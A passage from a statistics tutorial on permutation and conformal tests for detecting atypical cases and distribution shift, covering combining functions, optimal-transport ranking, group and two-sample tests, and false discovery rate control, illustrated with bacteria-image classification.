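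Because only ranks matter, the measures can be of different kinds. Corain and Salmaso (2013), in *A Permutation Approach for Ranking of Multivariate Populations*, combine continuous measurements, yes-or-no answers and ordered ratings, and note that the measures can far outnumber the cases. One of their examples is a test of detergents on 10 to 30 kinds of stain, with only a few repetitions. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't work directly when there are more measures than cases, because the covariance matrix then has no inverse.

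### Fisher, Tippett and Liptak

The combining function determines which kinds of strangeness the test detects best. The table gives three common functions and the p-values they produce for three pairs of partial p-values, assuming independent scores and a large reference set. $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, is used to convert partial p-values into z-values, so 0.05 becomes 1.64.

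| Function | Combined value | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.03 and 0.3 | 0.01 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | $-2\sum_k \ln p_k$ | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Tippett | $\max_k (1-p_k)$ | 0.19 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Liptak | $\sum_k \Phi^{-1}(1-p_k)$ | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.23 |

Fisher's function ranks cases exactly as the product does. Tippett's uses only the smallest partial p-value, so it is most sensitive to cases that are very strange in one respect. Liptak's, also known as Stouffer's, is most sensitive to cases that are moderately strange in every respect, because an ordinary result on one score cancels a strange result on another. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* shows that Liptak's function is the most powerful choice for two normally distributed statistics that shift by the same amount.

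Winkler and colleagues compared many combining functions in simulated brain-imaging studies with 2 to 16 measures. When only one measure had a real effect, Tippett's function generally had the most power. As more measures had an effect, Fisher's gained power fastest, and when all of them did, Tippett's was clearly less powerful. They also reanalysed a study in which 12 people felt painful heat on the face, hand and foot. Separate tests found only scattered responses in the insula, a brain region involved in pain. Fisher's and Liptak's functions detected robust activity on both sides, but Tippett's did not.

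The choice of combining function can greatly change the p-value for a single data set. Hlávka, Hlubinka and Hudecová (2023), in *Multivariate Quantile-Based Permutation Tests with Application to Functional Data*, simulated three samples of eight values each, of which only the third had a different mean. One statistic compared the first sample with the second, and another compared the first with the third. The combined p-value was 0.065 with Tippett's function, 0.140 with Fisher's and 0.360 with Liptak's. Tippett's gave the smallest p-value because only one of the two statistics reflected a real difference.

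These studies tested differences between samples, whereas Reehorst and Schniter tested single images, using 24 scores from networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first column of results below gives the average power against four other image collections, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For the other columns, they left one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes out of training and treated it as foreign, at a false-alarm rate of 25%.

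| Function | Other collections | Deer left out | Dogs left out | Average over ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 86.2% | 76.1% | 80.1% | 73.3% |
| Smallest p-value (Tippett) | 79.2% | 85.4% | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| Liptak | 86.3% | 77.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| Reehorst and Schniter's own | 86.2% | 81.9% | 81.0% | 75.2% |

They call the second method Bonferroni's, but they set its threshold to give the stated false-alarm rate, so an overcautious correction doesn't explain its weak result in the first column. Their own function adds up half the square of each z-value that clearly indicates strangeness and gives the others little weight, so ordinary scores can cancel strange ones only slightly. Its advantage is small, and no function is best in every column.

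Adding scores doesn't always increase power. With the same function, going from 4 scores to 24 raised average power from 82.6% to 86.2% against other collections, but lowered it from 80.3% to 75.2% when a class was left out. In the second task, the original four were by far the best individual scores, and the others mostly added noise.

Liptak's and Tippett's functions also have practical flaws when the reference set is small. The most ordinary case on any score has a partial p-value of 1, which Liptak's function turns into minus infinity, so that case can never be judged strange, whatever its other scores. Subtracting $1/(2(n+1))$ from every partial p-value fixes this and preserves the symmetry. Tippett's function produces ties, because a different case may rank first on each score. If a new cell ranks first on shape and a reference cell ranks first on texture, both have a smallest partial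 p-value of 1/20, and the combined p-value is 2/20, no better than Bonferroni's.

Winkler and colleagues avoid such ties by replacing the partial p-values with a smooth transformation of each statistic. The transformed values need not be valid p-values, because only the final comparison has to be valid.

### Ranking several measurements at once with optimal transport

A combining function can't detect an unusual combination of measurements if the partial p-values don't reflect it. In the earlier example of length and area, the ordinary cell at (1.5, 1.5) and the very strange one at (1.5, −1.5) are equally far from average on each measurement. If the two scores are the distances from the average length and the average area, both cells get the same partial p-values, so any function $f$ gives them the same combined value.

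Optimal transport offers a way to rank the measurements jointly. Sorting a list of numbers is the same as matching them to the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on with the smallest total squared distance. With several measurements per case, the user spreads $n+1$ points $u_1, \ldots, u_{n+1}$ through a ball of radius 1 and finds the one-to-one matching $\sigma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \lVert x_i - u_{\sigma(i)} \rVert^2,$$

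where $x_i$ is the list of measurements for case $i$. Cases in the middle of the data go to points near the centre, and extreme cases go to points near the edge. The distance from the centre serves as the combined score, so the p-value is

$$p = \frac{\#\{i \le n+1 : \lVert u_{\sigma(i)} \rVert \ge \lVert u_{\sigma(n+1)} \rVert\}}{n+1}.$$

The matching must include the new case. Ndiaye (2025), in *Beyond Uncertainty Sets*, explains that fitting a map to the reference cases alone and then applying it to the new one breaks the symmetry on which the guarantee depends. Finding the best matching takes time proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the number of cases makes it eight times slower. Thurin, Nadjahi and Boyer (2025), in *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction*, instead fit the map once on one part of the reference data and compare distances on the other part, as in the split procedure.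 *Multivariate Conformal Prediction using Optimal Transport* (2025) uses approximate maps that need less computation.

One advantage is that the ranking follows the shape of the data. Thurin and colleagues compared 90% regions for two-dimensional prediction errors drawn from a mixture of normal distributions, using rectangles with a Bonferroni correction, ellipses, and regions from optimal transport. All three contained the required share of new errors, but the transport regions were smaller. In a typicality test, a smaller region with the same false-alarm rate leaves more space outside it where unusual cases would be flagged.

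Hlávka and colleagues found that optimal transport had much more power than the ordinary combining functions when the signs of the statistics mattered. In one simulation, three samples of ten had means of 0, 0.5 and −0.5, so the two comparisons with the first sample tended to have opposite signs. Opposite signs are unusual under the null hypothesis, because both comparisons share the first sample. Optimal transport had 43% power, against 25% for Tippett's function, 19% for Fisher's and 11% for Liptak's. Its power fell to 20% when they discarded the signs before the matching. In another simulation, with four samples and three statistics, the ordinary combining functions were often better.

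Optimal transport is therefore likely to help a laboratory most with raw measurements, such as length and area, that can be unusually high or low. Nonconformity scores count as strange only when they are high. For these scores, Hlávka and colleagues' one-sided version uses only the part of the ball where all coordinates are positive. With the whole ball, a cell with very low scores could end up near the edge and look strange.

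The matching also indicates which measurements made a case strange. If the new case is matched to the point (0.57, 0.76), its squared distance from the centre is 0.57² + 0.76² = 0.90, of which the first measurement contributes 36% and the second 64%. In simulations where only one of two statistics reflected a real difference, Hlávka and colleagues found that this statistic contributed 94% to 98% of the squared distance on average.

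The arrangement of points can limit the test. With 1,000 cases and points on 20 rings of 50, the 50 cases on the outermost ring tie, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.05 instead of 0.001. Placing each point at a different distance from the center avoids ties, but the test may then need more points to work well. In one simulation with three statistics, increasing the number of points to 8,190 raised the power from 39% to 59%. Hlávka and colleagues could add points by drawing more random permutations, but a test of a single new case can have at most one more point than there are reference cases.

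### Choosing the function in advance

The proof requires the same combining function for every case. If the laboratory picks the function that makes the new cell look strangest after seeing that cell, it treats the new cell differently from the reference cells. With two independent scores and a threshold of 0.05, reporting the lowest of the Fisher, Tippett and Liptak p-values gives a false-alarm rate of about 7.5%.

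A laboratory that can't decide which of the three functions to use can include the choice in the test. For every case, including the reference cells, it computes the p-values from all three functions and takes the lowest. It then ranks the cases again by these lowest values. Winkler and colleagues use the same approach when they don't know whether an effect will be positive or negative. In every permutation, they compute Fisher's function for both directions and keep the larger value.

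In the example with 19 reference cells, Tippett's function gives the new cell a p-value of 0.15, because cells A and B each have a smaller partial p-value. Fisher's and Liptak's functions both give it 0.05, Liptak's with the small subtraction described above. None of the three functions gives any reference cell a p-value below 0.1, so the new cell still ranks first and the final p-value is 0.05.

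## Testing a group of new cases

A group of cases can be atypical even if each member would be typical on its own. Bienaise and Le Roux, in *Combinatorial Typicality Test in Geometric Data Analysis*, give the example of five gifted children whose average grade on a task is 20. Other children of their age average 15, with a standard deviation of 6. If grades are normally distributed, about 20% of children would score 20 or more, so a single grade of 20 is unremarkable. But the average of five grades has a standard deviation of 6/√5 = 2.7, so only about 3% of random groups of five would average 20 or more.

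For the same reason, a group test can detect shifts that are too small to show in one case. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and foreign images score half a standard deviation higher than typical ones. With a large reference set and a threshold of 0.05, a test of one image has 13% power, and a test of the average of 25 images has 80%. Nalisnick and colleagues applied a two-sided density score to groups of images, and its power also grew with group size.

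Testing new cases as a group also lowers the smallest possible p-value. With nine reference cases, the minimum is 0.1 for one new case. With three new cases, there are 220 ways to choose which cases to label as new, so the minimum is 1/220, or 0.0045. With 99 reference cases and ten new ones, there are 43 trillion ways, too many to try them all, so the minimum depends on how many random relabellings the user draws.

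The result applies to the group, not to its individual members. If the average score of 25 images is half a standard deviation too high, all 25 may have shifted by that amount, or five foreign images may each score 2.5 standard deviations too high while the other 20 are ordinary.

The null hypothesis is that the new cases and the reference cases are all exchangeable. This is often false because the cases in a group tend to share a source. Suppose half the variance in scores comes from differences between patients, and a laboratory compares 100 images from one new patient with a large reference set from many patients. A one-sided test of the average score at a threshold of 0.05 has a false-alarm rate of about 41%, because relabelling creates groups that mix images from many patients, while the new images all come from one patient. The laboratory can avoid this by averaging each patient's scores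 and treating the new patient as a single new case.

### Comparing a group with subsets of the reference population

With Bienaise and Le Roux's typicality test, the user can judge whether a group of $n$ individuals is typical of a reference population of $N$. Each individual is a point whose coordinates are its measurements. The user computes the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ from the group's mean point to the population's, using the population's covariance matrix $V$, then computes the same distance for every subset of $n$ individuals from the population. The p-value is the share of subsets whose distance is at least as large as the group's.

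Their main example compares the gait of 15 patients with Parkinson's disease, after they had taken medication, with that of 45 healthy subjects. Principal component analysis reduced six gait variables to two uncorrelated ones, called performance and style, with variances of 3.993 and 1.822 among the healthy subjects. The healthy subjects' mean point is (0, 0) and the patients' is (−1.057, −1.663), so

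$$D^2 = \frac{1.057^2}{3.993} + \frac{1.663^2}{1.822} \approx 0.280 + 1.518 = 1.798.$$

There are 344 billion ways to choose 15 of the 45 healthy subjects, so Bienaise and Le Roux drew 500,000 subsets at random. None had a squared distance as large as 1.798, and they concluded that the patients were atypical, with a p-value below 0.001. Angelopoulos and colleagues require adding 1 to the numerator and denominator when permutations are random, which would make the p-value 1/500,001, or 0.000002, instead of zero.

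For large groups and populations, a chi-square distribution can replace the random draws. The subsets' mean points are then roughly normal, with covariance matrix $\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{N-n}{N-1} V$, so the rescaled distance

$$n \cdot \frac{N-1}{N-n} \cdot D^2 = 15 \cdot \frac{44}{30} \cdot 1.798 = 39.6$$

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements. With two degrees of freedom, the probability of a value of at least $x$ is $e^{-x/2}$, which gives a p-value of $2.57 \times 10^{-9}$.

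This tiny number is not accurate. Bienaise and Le Roux prove that no subset can have a squared distance above $(N-n)/n$, which is 2 here, while the chi-square distribution has no upper limit. If the healthy subjects' measurements were roughly normal, even the 15 farthest out in one direction would have a squared distance of only about 1.2. The exact p-value is therefore probably zero, the value Le Roux (2015) gives for this example in *Combinatorial Inference in Geometric Data Analysis*.

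### Relabelling both groups together

The tests in the earlier sections could not give a p-value of exactly zero, because they always included the new case in its own comparison. The typicality test leaves the new group out and treats the reference population as completely known. That is appropriate for another of Bienaise and Le Roux's examples, which tests whether a committee is typical of the club that appointed it, because the reference population includes every member of the club. But the 45 healthy subjects are only some of the healthy people the researchers could have measured, and another 45 would have had a somewhat different mean.

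If we treat the healthy subjects as a sample, the difference between the two means has about $(N+n)/(N-n)$ times the variance that the typicality test assumes. In this example, the factor is 60/30 = 2. At a threshold of 0.05, the test would wrongly flag about 22% of groups of 15 healthy people. Correcting for this would not change the overall conclusion about the patients, but it might change one of the more detailed results. On performance alone, 3,045 of the 500,000 random subsets were as extreme as the patients, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.006. Doubling the variance raises this p-value to about 0.04, above the one-sided cutoff of 0.025 that Bienaise and Le Roux use for a 5% test.

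A homogeneity test treats both groups as samples. The user pools all the cases, reassigns the labels "reference" and "new" in every possible way or many times at random, and recomputes the difference between the groups each time. In Le Roux's two-group version, the statistic is the Mahalanobis distance between the two mean points, based on the covariance matrix of the pooled data. The actual labelling counts as one of the possibilities, so the p-value can't be zero.

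Suppose the reference values are the whole numbers from 2 to 10, the new values are 8.5, 11 and 12, and the statistic is the new group's average, which is 10.5. The highest average of any three reference values is 9, so the typicality test gives a p-value of 0/84. In the homogeneity test, 3 of the 220 possible groups of three average at least 10.5, namely the actual new group and the two groups that replace 8.5 with 9 or 10. The p-value is 3/220, or about 0.014.

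If the patients' measurements varied the same way as the healthy subjects', a homogeneity test of the Parkinson data would give a p-value of a few in ten thousand. That is still strong evidence, but much weaker than the p-value of $2.57 \times 10^{-9}$. The two tests nearly agree when the reference set is much larger than the group. With 10,000 reference images and 100 new ones, the factor $(N+n)/(N-n)$ is only 1.02.

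### The multi-response permutation procedure

The multi-response permutation procedure is a homogeneity test based on the distances between individual cases. It doesn't need a covariance matrix, so it works even when there are more measurements than cases. For groups $k = 1, \ldots, K$, the statistic is

$$\delta = \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k\, \xi_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is the average distance between two cases in group $k$ and $C_k$ is a weight that balances groups of different sizes. If the groups differ, cases in the same group are closer to each other than they would be after relabelling. The p-value is therefore the share of relabellings whose $\delta$ is at most the observed one.

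For example, if the reference values are 1, 2 and 4 and the new values are 7 and 8, the average distance is 2 within the reference group and 1 within the new group. With weights of 3/5 and 2/5, $\delta$ is 1.6. There are ten ways to choose two of the five values as the new group. The observed split has the lowest $\delta$ of the ten, so the p-value is 1/10. The next-lowest $\delta$ is 2.0, when 1 and 2 are the new group.

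Jayawardana and colleagues applied the procedure to their bacteria networks, using images of 21 strains from five species. For each image, they computed several measures of how much it differed from the training images, such as its average distance to the five nearest training images in various layers. For networks that could reconstruct images, they also used the reconstruction error. They rescaled each measure to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on held-out images of the training species. Each test used 3,000 random relabellings to compare a group of 100 test images with held-out images of one strain or species that the network had trained on.

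Most comparisons between strains of different species showed statistically significant differences, but comparisons within a species did not. Likewise, in tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, most pairs of classes differed significantly, but groups from the same class did not.

To test whether a group is foreign to the network, a user has to compare it with every species in training. The group is foreign only if it differs from all of them, so the user takes the largest p-value. The user doesn't need to correct for the number of comparisons, because a typical group of *E. coli* can be called foreign only if it fails the comparison with *E. coli*, which happens at most 5% of the time at a threshold of 0.05.

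Jayawardana and colleagues describe their method as a way to decide whether a "new sample" is in or out of distribution. The sample here is a batch of 100 images, although in machine learning the word often means one input. They did not report tests of single images. If the new group has only one case, it contains no pairs, so $\delta$ depends only on the distances among the remaining cases. $\delta$ is lowest when the case left out has the largest total distance to the others. The procedure is therefore the full conformal test of the earlier sections, with the total distance to all other cases as the nonconformity score.

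The study also leaves open how well the test would work in a hospital. Jayawardana and colleagues present the p-values as coloured grids and do not report how often repeated groups from a familiar species would be flagged. All the images in a group had the same strain or species label, whereas a patient's specimen may contain several species. If only 10 of 100 cells were *S. aureus*, the average shift would be a tenth as large. The images were also cut from larger whole-slide pictures, so a test could detect differences between slides instead of between bacteria. The lack of significant differences between strains of the same species is some evidence against this, if the strains were on different slides.

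### Distances, kernels and classifiers

Statisticians call any test of whether two groups come from the same distribution a two-sample test. Many such tests differ only in the statistic that they recompute after each relabelling. The energy distance is a common choice. As *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) defines it, the energy distance between groups $X$ and $Y$ is

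$$2\,\overline{d}_{XY} - \overline{d}_{XX} - \overline{d}_{YY},$$

where $\overline{d}_{XY}$ is the average distance between a case in one group and a case in the other, and $\overline{d}_{XX}$ and $\overline{d}_{YY}$ are the averages within each group.

Kernel tests use similarities instead of distances. A common similarity is $k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y \rVert^2/(2h^2)}$, which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for cases much farther apart than the bandwidth $h$. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

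$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{XX} + \overline{k}_{YY} - 2\,\overline{k}_{XY}.$$

A small bandwidth makes the test sensitive to fine detail, such as several narrow clusters replacing one broad one, while a large bandwidth makes it sensitive to broad shifts. Many recent versions combine several bandwidths or learn the kernel from the data. The test remains valid if the user learns the kernel on one part of the data and runs the permutation test on the rest.

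A classifier test trains a classifier to predict which group each case came from. If it does better than it would with random labels, the groups differ. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, measure accuracy on the same cases used for training. The comparison is fair even though a flexible classifier can memorise its training data, because they retrain it after every random relabelling and it memorises the random labels just as easily.

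One example comes from research on the war in Chechnya, which compared bombed villages with similar villages that had not been bombed. The two groups were almost perfectly balanced on each characteristic taken separately, but the classifier could still tell them apart because it also used combinations of characteristics. In simulations where the groups differed only in the correlations among three variables, the classifier test had more power than the energy test. A classifier that ignored combinations of variables detected nothing.

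When groups differ only in their averages, classifier tests generally have less power than tests that compare the averages directly. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017) found this in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, using simulations with 40 cases and 23 variables. One reason is that accuracy is a coarse measure, since 40 cases allow only about 40 different values. Another is that holding out data leaves fewer cases for training. From earlier theoretical work, they calculate that a linear classifier tested on a held-out half of the data needs at least 6.3 times as many cases as a direct comparison of the averages.

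*Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (Rolke, 2026) compares many two-sample tests, none based on classifiers, in a large set of simulations with 200 cases per group. Rolke set the size of each difference between the groups so that the best test would have power of about 80% to 90%. The table shows the average power of six of the tests.

| Test | Two variables | Five variables |
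|---|---|---|
| Kernel (MMD with ten bandwidths) | 90% | 82% |
| Aslan–Zech (logarithms of distances) | 87% | 74% |
| Baringhaus–Franz (similar to the energy distance) | 77% | 67% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 63% | 54% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 54% | 54% |
| Biswas–Ghosh (compares average distances) | 28% | 38% |

The kernel test was the best single choice, but no test was best in every case. The Biswas–Ghosh test had the lowest average power with two variables, yet it narrowly beat the kernel test on simulated data from particle physics. Rolke therefore recommends using a small set of tests, which the user can combine into one p-value as in the previous section.

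Power falls as the number of variables grows. *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* (2025) notes that the standard energy test loses power quickly in high dimensions. No test can avoid the problem entirely. English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, give the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect in the worst case. With $n$ cases per group and $d$ variables, it shrinks in proportion to

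$$n^{-2s/(4s+d)},$$

where $s$ measures how smooth the difference between the two densities is. With $s = 4$, halving the smallest detectable difference takes about five times as many cases if there are two variables, and about 23,000 times as many if there are 100.

This is a reason to reduce images to a few scores or features before testing them, as Jayawardana and colleagues did. Learning the kernel can also help. In *DUAL* (2025), a test that combined several learned kernels had more power than existing kernel and classifier tests on three pairs of data sets, including ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a later collection modelled on it.

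Adding reference cases also helps, even if the number of new cases is fixed. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) finds that kernel tests gain power from using all available cases, even if one group is much larger than the other. When comparing averages with 100 new cases, increasing the reference cases from 100 to 10,000 improves precision about as much as doubling both groups to 200 would.

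### When a difference is too small to matter

With enough cases, a two-sample test will flag any difference its statistic can detect, even an unimportant one. Suppose a new microscope raises the average score by 0.02 standard deviations. With a very large reference set and a threshold of 0.05, a test of 100 images would detect this shift 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, while a test of 100,000 images would detect it almost every time. A laboratory that retrained its network after each significant result would soon be retraining it unnecessarily.

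Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, point out that models trained on ImageNet often work well on similar datasets with a different distribution. They therefore test whether the difference between two datasets exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ instead of whether it exceeds zero. The tolerance can come from experience. For instance, a laboratory could use the difference measured between images from two microscopes on which its network is known to work equally well.

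Relabelling can't provide the p-value for such a test, because it relies on the labels being interchangeable. That is true only if the two distributions are identical, and the null hypothesis here allows them to differ by up to $\varepsilon$. Zhou and colleagues instead use a normal approximation that holds for large groups, so the false-alarm rate is not guaranteed for small ones.

They also adjust the MMD, because two pairs of distributions can have the same MMD but be very different in how easy they are to tell apart. For a kernel whose maximum is 1, their measure is

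$$\frac{\overline{k}_{XX} + \overline{k}_{YY} - 2\,\overline{k}_{XY}}{4 - \overline{k}_{XX} - \overline{k}_{YY}}.$$

Suppose the average similarity is 0.90 within each group and 0.88 between them. The squared MMD is 0.04 and the adjusted measure is 0.018. If the averages are instead 0.10 and 0.08, the squared MMD is still 0.04, but the adjusted measure is only 0.011 because the cases in each group are more spread out.

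A tolerance limits the size of a difference but ignores its direction. If the laboratory buys a better microscope, a two-sample test would flag the new images even if they are sharper than the reference images and easier to classify. Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, tests only whether the new group is worse than the reference group. The method reduces each case to an outlier score, which can be any nonconformity score or a stand-in for the model's expected error. It then compares the share of each group that scores above each of a range of thresholds, which are given different weights. Relabelling the cases gives a one-sided p-value, so a group with unusually low scores passes.

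The one-sided test only partly resolves the objection about large groups. It ignores improvements, and its weights can reduce the influence of changes among ordinary cases. But relabelling still compares the data with what we would expect if the two distributions were identical, so the test can flag a large enough group for a trivial worsening. The result also depends on whether a high outlier score indicates harm. Cells from a harmless new strain might score high even though the network classifies them correctly.

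Another option is to calibrate the test on groups known to be acceptable. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) runs its test repeatedly on groups drawn from the training distribution and chooses a cutoff that flags 5% of them. A laboratory could instead use groups from different days, technicians and microscopes, all with satisfactory accuracy, and treat each group as one reference case. Ordinary variation between groups would then not cause an alarm, however many images each group contained. The laboratory would need at least 19 such groups for a threshold of 0.05, and the new group would have to be exchangeable with them under the null hypothesis.

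The most direct test for harm would compare the model's error rates on the two groups, but the correct answers for new cases are often unavailable. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's errors and monitor those estimates as new cases arrive. In their experiments, this method had high power and controlled false alarms. But the second model also learns from past data, so its estimates may be least reliable for the cases that differ most from those data.

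## Setting the alarm threshold when many cases are checked

A group test gives one result for the whole group, so the laboratory has to test each image to find out which ones need a second look, and the false alarms add up. Suppose it checks 10,000 images, 1% of them show foreign species, and a threshold of 0.01 gives a power of 60%. On average, the test flags 60 of the 100 foreign images and 99 of the 9,900 typical ones. About 62% of the alarms are therefore false, even though each typical image had only a 1% chance of being flagged.

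### Base rates

If a share $\pi$ of the cases is out-of-distribution, the share of alarms that are false is about

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi \cdot \text{power}}.$$

With the same threshold and power, the share of alarms that are false would be 13% if a tenth of the images were foreign, and 94% if one in a thousand were.

The p-value doesn't account for the base rate, so it can be far from the probability that a case is typical. Suppose scores are normally distributed and foreign images score on average 2.58 standard deviations higher than typical ones, which gives the 60% power above. If 1% of images are foreign, an image with a p-value of exactly 0.01 has an 87% chance of being typical. Only 62% of the 159 alarms are typical images, because the alarms include images with much lower p-values, which are more often foreign.

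A lower threshold makes the alarms more reliable but misses more foreign images:

| Threshold | False alarms | Foreign images flagged (of 100) | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 495 | 82 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 60 | 62% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 13 | 7% |

The best row depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm a missed case does. If a technician can check an image in ten seconds, 495 false alarms take less than an hour and a half.

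### The false-alarm rate of one reference set

The 99 false alarms are an average over possible reference sets, but the laboratory collects one set and uses it for thousands of images. If that set happens to contain few high scores, every later typical image is more likely to cause a false alarm.

Bates and colleagues restate an earlier result that, if the cases are independent draws and the scores have no ties, the false-alarm rate for a given reference set follows exactly a $\text{Beta}(\ell,\, n+1-\ell)$ distribution. Here $\ell$ is the largest whole number that does not exceed $\alpha(n+1)$.

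With 999 reference cases and a threshold of 0.05, $\ell$ is 50. The test flags a new image if it scores above the 50th-highest reference score, so the false-alarm rate is the share of typical images above that score. For a randomly chosen reference image, the share of typical images that score above it is uniform between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate therefore has the same distribution as the 50th-smallest of 999 independent uniform numbers, which is Beta(50, 950). Its average is 5%, and 95% of reference sets give a rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

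| Reference cases | 95% range, threshold 0.05 | 95% range, threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.7–10% | 0.03–3.7% |
| 999 | 3.7–6.4% | 0.5–1.7% |
| 9,999 | 4.6–5.4% | 0.8–1.2% |

With $n$ reference cases and a threshold of $\alpha$, the false alarm rate varies by about $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ relative to its average, so a threshold five times lower needs five times as many reference cases for the same relative precision.

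Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that hold for the particular reference set being used. They replace the ordinary p-value $i/(n+1)$ with a larger number $b_i$, chosen so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the $i$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers is at most $b_i$ for every $i$ at once. The false-alarm rate then stays within the threshold for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of reference sets, whatever threshold the user picks, even if they pick it after looking at the scores.

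Adjusting the p-values lowers the power of the test. With 1,000 reference cases and $\delta = 0.1$, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the lowest possible one, 0.001, to 0.0046. An image now counts as atypical at a threshold of 0.05 only if its ordinary p-value is 0.033 or less, which lowers the power in the example from 82% to 77%. At a threshold of 0.01, the ordinary p-value must be 0.004 or less, and the power drops from 60% to 47%. A cruder adjustment adds 0.039 to every p-value, so no image could ever be flagged at 0.01.

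### Why p-values with shared reference cases are dependent

A reference set with few high scores gives low p-values to all new images. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of two typical new images have a correlation of exactly $1/(n+2)$, and that applying the same function, such as a logarithm, to both doesn't change the correlation.

With 998 reference cases, the correlation between two p-values is only 0.001, but it matters when someone combines many p-values. A laboratory could use Fisher's function, which an earlier section applied to several scores of one case, to combine the p-values of $m$ different images and test whether any of them is foreign. The textbook test assumes that the p-values are independent and compares Fisher's sum, $-2\sum_j \ln p_j$, with a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. The correlations multiply the variance of this sum by about $1+\gamma$,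 where $\gamma$ is the number of new cases divided by the number of reference cases. With three times as many new cases as reference cases, the true standard deviation is twice what the test assumes. A cutoff intended to be 1.645 standard deviations above the average is then only 0.82 above it, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. The rate is 12% with equal numbers of new and reference cases, and it approaches 50% as the ratio grows. For the worst tenth of reference sets, the rate at three to one is at least 71.7%.

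Bates and colleagues divide the sum's distance from its expected value, $2m$, by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$, and prove that this correction is valid for large samples. The relabelling tests in the previous section need no correction because they also reshuffle the reference cases.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all cases called atypical, counted as zero if there are none. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it in practical terms as the share of investigation effort that is wasted. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. For $m$ new cases and a target rate $\alpha$, it has three steps:

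1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest, $p_{(1)} \le \cdots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le k\alpha/m$.
3. Flag the $k$ cases with the lowest p-values, or none if no $k$ qualifies.

Suppose ten images have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.026, 0.045, 0.048 and five values above 0.2, and the target is 0.1. The limits for the first five are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value is above its limit, but the fifth is below its limit, so the procedure flags all five images. A Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with 0.01 and flag only one image.

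Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, explain the procedure as an estimate of the share of false alarms. If the user flags every new case that scores at least $t$, the estimate is

$$\frac{m}{n+1} \cdot \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference scores} \ge t\}}{\#\{\text{new scores} \ge t\}}.$$

The procedure uses the number of reference scores above a cutoff $t$ to estimate how many typical new cases will score above it. It then picks the lowest cutoff at which the estimated share of false alarms among all alarms is within the target. For the 10,000 images, a target of 10% gives a p-value threshold between about 0.0001 and 0.0002, at which the laboratory finds roughly 15 of the 100 foreign images.

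The dependence that invalidates Fisher's test does not invalidate this procedure. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values are positively dependent in a technical sense, and an earlier theorem by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli guarantees control of the false discovery rate under that kind of dependence. This control can also be proved directly. Suppose we pool one typical new image's score with the $n$ reference scores, without noting which score is its own. The pooled scores and the other new images' scores determine how many images, $R$, the procedure will flag if it flags this one. Given those scores, the image's p-value is equally likely to be any multiple of $1/(n+1)$ up to 1, so the probability that it is at or below $\alpha R/m$ is at most $\alpha R/m$. If flagged, the image adds $1/R$ to the share of flags that are false alarms, so on average it adds at most $\alpha/m$.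 There are at most $m$ typical images, so the expected share is at most $\alpha$.

If the batch contains no foreign images, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate is the probability of at least one alarm. A laboratory that runs the procedure daily with a target of 10% can therefore expect alarms on up to one day in ten even when the batches contain no foreign images. The proof doesn't cover the weighted p-values described earlier, for which Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend a different procedure.

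This guarantee also holds only on average over reference sets. Bates and colleagues measured how much results vary from one reference set to another on seven public data collections, in which 10% of the new cases were outliers. They used at most 2,000 reference cases and a target false discovery rate of 20%. They also applied Storey's correction, which estimates the share of typical cases in each batch and relaxes the procedure accordingly. For five of the collections, the table gives the false discovery rate that one reference set in ten exceeded and the average power.

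| Data | Rate exceeded by one set in ten: ordinary p-values | Same, adjusted p-values | Power: ordinary | Power: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Network intrusions | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

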